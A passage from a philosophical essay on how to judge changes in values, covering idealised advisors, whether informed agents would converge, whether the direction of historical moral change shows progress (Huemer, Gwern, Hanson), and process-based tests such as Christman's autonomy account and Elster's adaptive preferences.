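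We can't rule out a method of idealising a person by saying that he wouldn't choose it if he were better informed and more thoughtful. That appeals to an idealised version of him, and the question is how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring the idealised agent to approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help, because self-endorsement is so easy to obtain. We could add further checks, such as having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while another ten examine every step, but one could still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or who should check the examiners' work.

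A further problem is that someone's values may depend on the order in which they learn things, even when their factual beliefs do not. Under Bayes' rule, if one piece of evidence triples the odds of a claim and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times the original whichever comes first. But suppose a man's feelings about a group are measured from −100 (hatred) to 100 (love), start at 0, and move halfway towards each new impression. If he has a good experience worth 100 and then a bad one worth −100, his feelings go to 50 and then to −25. If the bad one comes first, they go to −50 and then to 25. The same two experiences leave him disliking the group or liking it, depending on their order.

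In real cases, the order in which someone learns facts can affect what she ends up valuing. The woman considering the religious community might read about abusive sects before she joins and spend the year looking out for signs of pressure. If she reads the same books after she has made friends there, she may see them as attacks on people she loves. She could know the same facts by the end in both cases but value different things. Railton, who noticed this problem, hoped to work out what A+ would want by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief, but said this depended on the order not mattering in the end, which he called a big "if".

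Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to show how different an idealised self might be from the actual one. He would probably need a mind far beyond a human one to have anything like full information, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny machines that work like mirrors. It can't explain the attraction in terms he would understand, but it says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and compares it to abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

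Galaxy Joe, an imagined version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy, may have discovered something valuable that Carlsmith is too limited to appreciate, or he may have come to care about something that has nothing to do with what Carlsmith values. Carlsmith already knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but this would be true in either case, so it doesn't help him tell which is the case. Galaxy Joe's greater knowledge makes his advice harder for Carlsmith to check. A convert who says that outsiders can't understand until they join is asking for the same kind of trust.

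Carlsmith thinks it is up to him how far to defer to an advisor, even one that knows much more than he does, but he doesn't conclude that people should ignore wiser versions of themselves. He would listen to an imaginary "ghost" of himself that could travel anywhere and see how his actions affected other people, and he trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. He also doesn't need every possible advisor to agree. If hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, he can reasonably decide against it.

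### Whether informed people would agree

Many of these problems would matter less if every fully informed and careful agent ended up with the same values. Nobody would then have to choose between advisors, and learning things in a different order would make no lasting difference.

Michael Smith defends this kind of convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that when people say there is a reason to do something, they are claiming that everyone would want it done in those circumstances if they were fully rational. Fully rational people would have all the relevant true beliefs, no relevant false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires. Smith thinks the history of moral argument gives some grounds for expecting agreement, since disputes over slavery and democracy, for example, once seemed as hard to settle as today's.

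In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit likewise predicted that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Much present disagreement involves factual mistakes, self-interest or people using different concepts, so it does not show that Parfit was wrong. Railton adds that as people's beliefs become more similar, their desires generally do too, though he does not claim that everyone's basic interests would be the same.

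Sharon Street argues against convergence by considering people with very strange values who make no mistakes by their own standards. One example, from Parfit's earlier work, is a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street replies that people judge the man too quickly because they picture an ordinary person with one odd gap in his concerns. An ordinary person would regret the choice every Tuesday and soon be in conflict with himself. Street thinks that a coherent person with this indifference would have to be very different from us, and that once we imagine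 him in detail, it is much less obvious that he is making a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to a perfectly coherent and well-informed person whose highest aim is to torture others. On Street's view, he need not be wrong about what he has reason to do, though other people would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

If Street is right that such agents are possible, Smith's claim about all fully rational agents is false. Parfit's prediction could still be true of human beings, who share much of their psychology. But the prediction depends heavily on what counts as a distorting influence. If a strong attachment to one's nation counts, Mahler is excluded from the start, but someone who prizes that attachment will say that detachment is the real distortion. Unless people can identify distortions without looking at the values they produce, the prediction risks becoming true by definition.

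The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, but that agreement came partly from wars, laws and schooling as well as argument. It would support Smith only if people had reached it while well informed and free from pressure. Even then, they might agree for some reason other than truth, as Paul's vampires did. Carlsmith considers the possibility that some idea would capture every version of him on the way to full knowledge.

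Some proposals for artificial intelligence depend on how this dispute turns out. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wishes agreed. In the Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to accept the correct moral view and act on it, and they see trade and compromise between people with different values as a partial substitute.

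### What knowledge can correct

Knowledge gives a later agent authority over any part of an old value that depended on a mistake. People often hold a value for several reasons, and new facts may undermine only some of them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many people valued chastity partly because doctors taught that masturbation caused blindness and insanity. A later society that knows this is false is right to give up that reason for the old rules, and anyone who relied on it should agree. But someone who valued chastity as a form of devotion to God still has that reason.

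Defenders of an old value don't always know which reasons it depends on, and some will find new reasons when a fact goes against them. The best test is whether people drop the value when they learn the fact without also going through a conversion. If most of them do, the value probably rested on a factual mistake. If only people who have joined a new movement drop it, something other than the fact may be responsible.

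Defenders of the British slave trade called it a nursery for seamen because they believed it trained sailors the navy would need in wartime. In the 1780s the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson collected the crew records of slave ships and showed that their sailors died at a very high rate. Anyone who had supported the trade for the navy's sake now had a reason to oppose it, even if they cared no more about the captives than before. A merchant who wanted only the profits could have accepted the same figures and kept trading.

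## Why the direction of a change does not show that it is an improvement

The direction in which values changed doesn't show that they improved, though people often appeal to it when facts can't settle a disagreement about values. They say that over several centuries many societies have become more tolerant and have come to care about more people, so the later values are better and anyone who clings to the older ones is on the wrong side of history. To call that change an improvement, they need a standard, which they can take from the later values, the earlier values or something independent of both.

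The first two standards give almost automatic verdicts, as they did for Newton and Mahler. A country that has grown more tolerant for a century has improved by the values it ended up with, and so has one that has grown more devout, which makes the verdict circular. Both countries have probably declined by the values they started with.

An independent standard avoids both problems. Someone might hold that everyone's suffering counts equally and that a society is better the more it acts on this. She may be correct, but she can apply this standard to two sets of values without knowing which came first. Suppose two countries have identical, tolerant laws and attitudes today, but one burned heretics until 1700 and the other never did. If tolerance is good, both now have good values in that respect. The first country has improved, but only because its old values were worse by her standard. If it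 had gone from tolerance to burning heretics, it would have declined by the same standard.

### What a direction leaves open

Any large change in values has more than one direction. A country that repeals its blasphemy law becomes both more tolerant and less reverent, and someone who mentions only the gain in tolerance has chosen the description that suits his own values.

The direction people cite most often, towards wider moral concern, is also hard to measure. *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, an essay on moral progress, distinguishes how many beings a society cares about from how much weight it gives to each. Few societies gave women no moral standing at all, so much of what people call widening was an increase in the weight given to those already included. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If 100 villagers stop giving one another full consideration and instead give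 a tenth as much to each of 1,000 people, their concern becomes wider but shallower, and calling it "more inclusive" doesn't show that it has improved.

The direction of a change also does not show where the change should stop. The same essay notes that people can extend moral concern too far, perhaps to things that have no welfare or interests. Most liars would improve by becoming more honest, but a man who tells every acquaintance what he thinks of their looks has gone further in the same direction without improving.

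The current direction of change is also not a safe moral guide for people living through it. When Newton took command of a slave ship in 1750, the British slave trade had been growing for about a century, so a captain who took his morals from the trend would have felt confident that his work was acceptable.

### Changes that seem to reveal the true self

People sometimes avoid naming a standard by saying that a change brought out who someone really was. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* may feel that Scrooge found himself when he became generous, though few would say the same of a generous man who became a miser. If we could identify a person's true self without relying on our own values, that self might serve as the independent standard.

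Experiments suggest that whether we think a change is good affects whether we attribute it to a person's true self. In *Value judgments and the true self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people to imagine someone very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed. One story was about a deadbeat father, and another was about a man from a culture that supports terrorism. Participants chose whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self (the deepest part of his being), his surface self (what he had learned from society or others) or neither. They also gave a rating on a scale. They were much more likely to see the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. Whether the change was good or bad accounted for about 39% of the variation in their choices and 33% of the variation in their ratings.

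A second study tested whether this depends on what the observer thinks is good. The 201 participants described themselves as liberal or conservative and rated changes towards liberal or conservative values. Each side tended to see the true self in changes towards its own values. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation, but chance alone would rarely produce it (*F*(1, 199) = 8.44, *p* = .004).

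In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with a much larger sample of 803 Americans and found the same pattern. The effect of good against bad changes was smaller than before, at 20% and 22% on the two measures. They had expected this because they thought the original figures were probably too high. The effect of the observer's politics was far larger, at 35%, though the two political figures aren't strictly comparable because Lee and Feldman had altered the rating scale and let people describe themselves as independent. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports, the journal platform that reviewed the study, the result held whether the observers were liberal or conservative.

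An abolitionist reading Newton's pamphlet in 1788 might have said that the real Newton had finally emerged, while a Liverpool merchant might have said that campaigners had swayed him. Neither remark would be independent evidence about the change. The experiments used short stories about strangers, and people may judge more carefully when they know someone well. The results don't show whether anyone has a true self, or whether the abolitionist's values were right, but they do make it unwise to treat "he became himself" as a reason to think he became better.

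### Direction as evidence

A defender of direction can accept everything so far and still make the more modest claim that direction is evidence of improvement rather than the standard for it. Suppose doctors keep lowering their estimate of the safe dose of a drug for two hundred years. If they have been learning from their patients, the trend suggests that the first estimate was too high, and a layman could infer this without knowing the correct dose. Perhaps people can learn from the history of values in the same way.

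Michael Huemer develops this idea in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, though most people in history were not.

Huemer collects evidence of a long movement towards this outlook. He cites estimates that other humans caused 10% to 30% of all deaths in what he calls primitive societies. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Past generations called Alexander "the Great" because he conquered so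 many people, but a leader who did the same now would more likely be reviled as a criminal.

He gives three reasons for thinking this process was not random. The changes concern many separate issues but fit one coherent outlook, they have moved in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. He argues that the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have slowly been finding this out.

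This explanation requires some way for a moral truth to affect what people believe, since the injustice of slavery cannot act on people directly. Huemer assumes that people can learn some moral truths by reasoning, much as they learn mathematics, although emotion, self-interest and upbringing distort their judgement. People who are a little less biased than their neighbours notice some of their society's errors and argue for a small reform, because a large one would seem absurd even to them. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions in 1689 but refused it to atheists. Once people had accepted his reform, it was easier for a later generation to see that atheists deserved toleration too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders.

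If opinion changes in this way and slavery is seriously unjust, people would probably come to see it as unjust and abolish it. In this sense, slavery's injustice helps explain its abolition without directly causing anything.

Huemer's argument avoids the circularity of the simple appeal to direction. He calls the trend "moral progress", but he could describe all of his evidence without moral words. He treats the correctness of liberalism as a hypothesis and asks whether it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, which is how scientists often argue for a theory. So the three-way argument about standards does not refute him, and his case depends on how well the rival explanations account for the evidence.

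### What the trend leaves out

An older, related version of the trend concerns who receives moral consideration. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that people's benevolence at first covers only the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affects how they treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compares reasoning to an escalator. Once people start defending their conduct to others in terms that don't favour themselves, they find it hard to justify applying such reasoning only to their own group.

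Some people use this trend to predict future values. They argue that if the circle will one day include farm animals, we should stop eating meat now so that our descendants won't despise us. Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, finds such predictions odd, because people who already knew what they would learn would have no reason to wait. As with the woman considering the religious community, a foreseeable change of opinion gives someone a reason to change now only if they already trust what will cause it.

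Gwern's main objection is that the moral circle seems to expand steadily because defenders of this trend leave out the cases where it shrank. People in ancient Greece consulted gods on matters of state, fed them and feared offending them. Hardly anyone does so now, even in countries where most people believe in a god. The dead have also lost moral standing. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins on New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. The college kept the choir, but it now has one chaplain and no clerks and says two prayers a year for him.

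A defender of the expanding circle will answer that people stopped honouring Apollo because they stopped believing in him, which is a correction of a factual belief rather than a change in values. That is fair, but she has to apply the same rule to the cases that seem to support her. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man is not humane for setting no mousetraps if he believes there are no mice in the house. Europeans stopped executing witches mainly because they stopped believing in witches, so the end of the witch trials isn't a clear example of wider concern either. Better knowledge also doesn't explain every narrowing of the circle. English law has long prevented people from controlling property indefinitely after they die, but not because lawmakers discovered that the dead never had any wishes.

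Other changes have gone back and forth. Gwern describes parts of northern Europe that used little judicial torture under their own early governments and a good deal under Rome. After Rome fell, they relied on juries and fines, then took up torture again when stronger states revived Roman law, and finally gave it up. Huemer cites the abolition of torture over the past four hundred years as part of the liberal trend, but that period covers only the last decline in its use. The treatment of infants and foetuses has also varied, with some societies requiring the killing of deformed newborns and others forbidding even abortion.

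Leaving out such cases can make a big difference. Huemer's summary names nine matters on which attitudes have become more liberal: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If nine issues were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going the liberal way would be 1 in 512. But if there were eighteen such issues, on average nine would go the liberal way by chance, and a historian who remembered only those would report nine out of nine.

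Huemer can hardly find a matter on which opinion has become less liberal. A reader commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias suggests that slavery is one, if we look at a longer period. The reader argues that chimpanzees have no slaves and hunter-gatherers fight on a small scale, but farming gave people a use for captive labour and a reason to conquer land. If this is right, one of the largest changes in how people treated others was in an illiberal direction for thousands of years.

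These examples weaken the claim about millennia more than the claim about recent centuries. Gwern thinks that the claim that ethics has grown ever more inclusive depends on cherry-picking if it covers more than about five centuries. But he also defends a version of Francis Fukuyama's thesis that Western liberal democracy has no credible rival as an ideal for modern societies. A critic can therefore accept that much of the world has moved towards liberal values in recent times and still ask why it did.

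### How aimless change looks from the end

Part of the answer may lie in where the observer stands. Suppose a society's position on some moral scale moves by one unit in each period, and a coin toss decides whether it moves left or right. The society is going nowhere in particular. To see how far it typically gets in *n* steps, add up the steps and square the total. This gives *n* squared steps, each equal to 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero because the tosses are independent. The average squared distance is therefore *n*, and the typical distance is its square root:

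typical distance after *n* steps = √*n*.

The society's position 400 steps ago is typically 20 units from its present one, its position 100 steps ago 10 units, and its position 25 steps ago 5 units. To people alive now, distant ancestors will seem to have had very foreign values, more recent ones will seem closer, and the whole history will look like an approach to the present. People living 200 steps ago would have seen an approach to their own position instead, and could have written an equally confident history of progress.

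The fact that older values are further from ours is not evidence of improvement, or even of a trend. We could detect a real trend from how the distance grows as we look further back. Suppose each step has a 60% chance of going towards our present position, instead of 50%, so that the society moves towards it by an average of a fifth of a unit per step.

| Steps ago | Typical distance, coin-toss steps | Average distance, 60% of steps towards us |
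|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 |

The two histories look much the same over 25 steps but different over 400, because fair coin tosses would take a society as far as 80 units in fewer than one in ten thousand histories. Someone with a good record of the distant past could therefore tell a trend from random drift, provided that she chose her scale before looking at the record. If she builds the scale from whatever has changed, every history will seem to move straight along it.

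Huemer can answer part of this. Equality, dignity and opposition to violence plainly belong together, so he didn't invent a scale to fit the record. He contrasts liberalism with an invented creed, "schliberalism", which combines the views that foetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible. A steady movement towards schliberalism would be a curiosity, but one towards a coherent outlook needs an explanation, and he is right that a simple coin-toss model can't easily provide it.

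But aimless change need not follow that model. Gwern mentions the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's comparison of evolution to the walk of a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. Each step is as likely to take him towards the wall as away from it, except when he is touching it, because he can't go through it. Over time he ends up further from the wall, and after 400 steps his typical distance from it is again 20, always on the same side. Gould thought that life grew more complex in the same way, because it began about as simple as it could be. Moral concern may have a similar wall. If early people cared only about their families and immediate neighbours, their concern could hardly get narrower, and later generations would probably have wider concern even if nothing favoured it.

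Change can also have momentum. Another reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that prestigious people gain approval by expressing values that already appeal to others, who then copy them, so each change depends on earlier ones. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and opinion on some matter moves one way or the other in each. If an independent coin toss decided each direction, the chance of twelve generations in a row moving the same way would be about 1 in 2,048. But if each generation has a 90% chance of continuing in its parents' direction, the chance is about 31%. Three hundred years of steady movement would then be unsurprising, and the direction could reverse in any generation.

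### Drift, selection and truth

Huemer needs more than a strong case against aimless change, because social or economic selection might also produce a steady trend. Some values help the people or societies that hold them grow rich, win wars or attract imitators, and these values can spread whether or not they are true.

Suppose someone starts by giving drift, selection and truth-tracking a probability of one third each. She thinks the liberal trend had a 1% chance of occurring under drift and a 50% chance under each of the others. After observing the trend, she should give drift about 1%, and selection and truth-tracking about 49.5% each. Truth-tracking has become more probable, so direction is evidence for it in this example, but it is still no more probable than selection. If she instead thought that selection made the trend more likely than truth-tracking did, she should favour selection.

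Huemer argues against several explanations of this kind, starting with the idea that natural selection gave people their moral values. If liberal values had always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution might explain the illiberal values of the past but not the liberal ones of today. If they began to help only recently, natural selection has had too little time to spread them, and nothing suggests that American racists of the 1960s started having fewer children than other people. This argument seems to rule out genetic change as the explanation.

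He then considers whether people have an inborn tendency to become liberal when they are prosperous and safe. He objects that aristocrats were prosperous and safe for centuries while they oppressed everyone else. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an aristocrat's wealth usually came from land and from the people he controlled. He stood to lose far more from equality than a prosperous clerk in a modern city does.

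Perhaps slavery suited farming economies and became less useful as industry spread. Huemer raises a similar objection to this economic explanation. He says it would account for only one change, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate economic causes also produced women's suffrage, democracy and a dislike of war at about the same time. This objection works against separate explanations for each change, but less well against one cause with many effects. The reader of Overcoming Bias who discussed early slavery also argues that steam engines supplied far more power than slaves, and that industry made Britain strong enough to suppress slavery elsewhere. As cities became the main source of wealth, conquering farmland became less profitable. Industry also gave women more chances to earn their own wages. If industrialisation had all these effects, it would be no coincidence that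 the changes happened together.

Huemer's best evidence against selection is the content of liberal values. Genetic and cultural selection should both favour loyalty to one's own family and group, but liberals believe that all persons are morally equal. He thinks this belief looks more like the product of reflection than like a bias. That is a good point, though selection might favour such a belief in large societies where people trade and work with strangers. The point also depends on what liberals believe rather than on the direction of the change, so someone could have made it in 1500, before most of the trend had happened.

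In his writing on cultural drift, the economist Robin Hanson argues that selection has become too weak to correct harmful changes in values. In his account, the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy more successful neighbours. Now it has a few very large ones, whose values change quickly while wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their customs. He regards falling birth rates as a sign that values have drifted in a harmful direction.

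Hanson also needs a standard to call the drift harmful, and his is roughly whether a culture can sustain itself. This standard doesn't depend on what people now approve of, and many people care about survival whatever else they value. But it isn't a complete standard for values. Slave-owning societies sustained themselves for thousands of years, and a birth rate below replacement may be a serious problem for a society without showing that its views on torture are mistaken.

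Hanson notes that standard decision theory describes people who change their beliefs but never their values. Within this theory, a person can accept a culture's new values only as a means to deeper values that stay the same, and Hanson asks what those deeper values could be. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that people might want above all not to seem odd to their community. If so, they would follow their culture in any direction, and the fact that millions of people had adopted its new values would not be evidence that the change was an improvement.

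To separate truth-tracking from its rivals, we need evidence on which they disagree.

| Evidence | Aimless drift | Social or economic selection | Truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many issues moving one way for centuries | Unlikely, unless changes have momentum and affect one another | Likely while conditions favour it | Likely |
| Values after those conditions reverse | No particular response | Values reverse too | Values mostly hold |
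| Isolated societies in different conditions | Values scatter | Values vary with conditions | Values converge |
| When change happens | At any time | When the new values begin to pay | When people find or hear better reasons |

The record is mixed on what happens to values when conditions reverse. Gwern suggests that the United States stopped executing traitors because no traitor could now do it much harm, and he suspects that executions would return if the country were in real danger. He also notes that Americans condemned waterboarding as torture when others used it, until their government took it up in the War on Terror. This is what we would expect if values change by selection. President Obama banned the practice in 2009. A defender of truth-tracking might count the ban as a recovery, but Americans were also less afraid by then.

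Isolated societies would provide the most useful evidence, but hardly any exist. Huemer compares the spread of liberal values to the agreement of astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela on the age of the Earth. Those astronomers have also learned from one another, but any of them can check the result by examining the rocks. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from a foreign navy, a colonial ruler or a trading partner, so a hundred such abolitions are much closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

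The timing of moral change is some evidence against the view that values change because people discover moral truths. According to an Overcoming Bias reader's summary, Hanson points out that people knew the arguments for many new values long before they accepted them. Gwern similarly asks why moral progress became visible only in the last five centuries, when Western philosophers had already been working on ethics for two thousand years. Huemer can reply that reform is slow because each generation sees only a little further than the last. But this explains gradual change better than sudden change, and slavery lost its legal standing in most of the world within about a century after lasting for millennia. The reader who summarises Hanson thinks the arguments were always good, but that people could act on them only as wealth and leisure grew. If he is right, economic conditions explain when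 values changed, while truth helps explain which values people adopted, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether truth played a part.

A better test is whether people adopted the new values even when they had to give something up. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, a simple economic explanation of British abolition fails, and the campaigners' moral convictions probably made a difference. But people have also made great sacrifices for terrible convictions. To infer that the abolitionists' belief was true from how strongly they held it, Huemer would need to know how they came to hold it, and the direction in which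 public opinion later moved doesn't show that.

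## Judging a change by the process that produced it

People who disagree about whether a value is right can often agree about how someone came to hold it. Ammann compares Daniel and Elsa, neither of whom cared for jazz at first. Daniel suspected he was missing something, so he spent several weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he came to love the music. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Most people would trust Daniel's change and worry about Elsa's. The merits of jazz can't explain the difference, because both ended up loving the same thing.

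Perhaps a value change deserves trust if it came about in the right way, but it is hard to say which ways are right without first deciding which values are good. Philosophers have proposed several tests, mostly to find out whether a person's values are her own rather than whether they are good. A test can do this well and still be poor at detecting corruption.

### Methods that would have worked with any message

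Carlsmith imagines Bob, a fiery orator who convinces a listener that two plus two is five. She is clearly wrong, and anyone can show her why. If Bob instead converts her to a new ideal, arithmetic can't settle whether she is wrong, and it is harder to say whether he persuaded her or brainwashed her. One possible sign of brainwashing is that the method would have worked whatever the message was. If Bob could have talked her into any ideal, or if a pattern of flickering pixels could have converted her, then she didn't accept the new ideal because of its merits.

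A moral realist can explain why this matters. If Bob would have convinced her whether or not the ideal was correct, her conviction is no evidence for it. The test rightly flags Elsa's conversion, since the cult's methods would presumably have worked just as well for an unrelated cause. Carlsmith points out that subjectivists can't give this explanation, because they deny there is an independent truth for her conviction to track. They could still object that her values would depend on which orator reached her first.

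The same test flags many harmless attachments. Most people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and the same is true of families. A defender of the test can reply that loving them involves no claim that needs evidence. A woman from Leeds can accept that a woman from Lyon has equally good reason to love Lyon. The test becomes relevant only if she claims that Leeds is the better city and that everyone ought to prefer it.

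Ordinary upbringing is a harder case, because parents who teach a child that cruelty is wrong do mean it to apply to everyone. They teach it by example, praise and repetition, just as other parents teach that some families are unclean. Most children would have absorbed either lesson. The test therefore flags nearly everybody's basic values, including decency as well as bigotry.

It may help to ask where the parents' beliefs came from. A schoolgirl would believe whatever her atlas gave as the capital of Mongolia, but her belief is reliable because the map-makers checked. Similarly, a community might pass on its morals by methods that could teach any morals, yet have arrived at its own by noticing which rules made people miserable. The important question is then how the community chose its rules, and people who believe that some families are unclean will say that centuries of experience support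 theirs.

The test also misses methods that work only because of their content. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether to read it. The novel passes the test because nobody could put a different message into it and get the same effect. It may still be a form of brainwashing, or it may show readers a way of life that really is more compelling. She would believe the second after reading it, but her approval would be weak evidence. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about a machine that produces bliss so strong that its users come to regard time inside it as the highest good. Its rewards affect the brain much as those of travel, good food and romantic love do, so it isn't obvious whether the users have become addicted or discovered something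 valuable.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on how one describes the method. Reading novels can lead people to almost any values, but reading this novel leads them only to egoism. People can therefore condemn a conversion by describing its method broadly, or defend it by describing the same method narrowly.

### Whether the agent would accept how it happened

The philosopher John Christman leaves the judgement to the person who changed. His original version of the test, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), concerns whether a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which are roughly these:

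1. She did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had been paying attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later moved the emphasis from the process to its result. The person now has to consider how she came by a trait and ask whether, knowing this, she would feel deeply alienated from it, that is, want to reject it and resist its effects. This revision allows for ordinary upbringing. A man may think his parents were too strict, and might have resisted them if he had understood what they were doing, but still accept the character they gave him.

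Christman illustrates a failure of autonomy with a woman who discovers that she is devoted to her revolutionary activities only because of a kidnapping and torture she had forgotten. If she would disavow the revolutionary cause on learning this, her devotion was not autonomous. This verdict seems right, and we can reach it without deciding whether the revolution was a good idea.

But reflection can also turn people against the better part of themselves. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while married to his estranged wife. Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving. But he was raised as a Christian to be faithful, so when he reflects on his feelings he takes them for a friend's concern for a relative. Under the test, his love would count as alien to him, although it is more truly his own than the scruples he judges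 it by. Even favourable reflection can do harm. Christman imagines someone announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner would be shaken even if she had decided she valued it more than ever.

The test could also miss the worst manipulation. Christman himself criticises a similar proposal because conditioning might be so fierce that the victim would identify with her new desires even after learning where they came from. He also notes that manipulators could shape a person's whole life so thoroughly that all her values fit together. He therefore excludes reflection if its result is guaranteed by a distorting influence, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves people little chance to raise questions. This should exclude Elsa's reflection if the cult is still drugging her. Jude's case is less clear, since his education also did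 a good deal to settle his conclusions.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds the test too weak in another respect. Only deep alienation counts as failure, so a person can have serious misgivings about a value and still pass. An example would be a recruit who dislikes how his movement won him over, but not enough to want to leave.

Mahler also seems to pass, since he knew that reading Hegel had changed his mind and he welcomed the result. Christman can accept this result, because his account of autonomy puts no restriction on what people value. He argues that for any process someone might call a violation of autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* likewise allows that people may autonomously endorse authoritarian values. So the test may well show that Mahler's nationalism was his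 own, but it doesn't address the main objection to that nationalism.

The review also points out that, because the reflection is hypothetical, other people can in principle do it on someone's behalf. This makes the test easy to abuse. Mahler's opponents could say that he would have been horrified by his views if he had reflected properly, and his admirers could say the same of the ministers who used to be his comrades.

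### Preferences that shrink to fit

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to challenge utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By their standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm if he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them because he was kept from them. The fox's preference is adaptive, like the clown's gladness about his broken legs. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that people adapt because it is painful to want what they can't have.

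To apply this to a value change, we ask whether the person gave up the old value because she could no longer act on it. Suppose a girl wants to study medicine, her parents refuse to pay, and within a year she thinks book learning is for snobs. Her new opinion of learning deserves little trust. We could also test it by offering her a place at a medical school and seeing whether she still holds it.

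Elster objected to some kinds of adjustment but approved of character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to separate character planning from the kinds he objected to. The fault can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously too. Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the explanation for the preference is hidden from the person and would stop being the explanation if she knew it.

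He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream on the screen. The audience find that they want ice cream and suppose that this is because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may find their own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises that he thinks so only because they are too high.

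Elster's test would wrongly flag some people who cope well with misfortune. A runner who loses a leg might, over several years and without noticing, come to care less about sport and more about music and his friends. The loss explains the change, but few people would call it corruption. Colburn's version handles this case better, since the runner could learn that his injury had turned him towards music and love it just as much. Elster also mentions two signs that may help. Adaptive preferences usually downgrade what is out of reach, whereas character planning more often upgrades what is available, and adaptive preferences tend to go further than the circumstances require. The runner would sound like the fox if he now said that athletics was always childish, but not if he loved music and still enjoyed watching a good race.

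Some troubling changes have little to do with limited options. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants to avoid washing the dishes, but just as strongly wants to be free of disobedient desires. In one place Elster says that a preference is acceptable when a person's preferences about her own preferences have shaped it. By that standard, if she stifles her reluctance to wash up, this is acceptable character planning. Colburn objects that her wish to be obedient is itself suspect. It may be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little. But her parents could also have instilled it in a society that offered her plenty, and then checking for unavailable options would not reveal the problem.

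### Measures that replace what they measure

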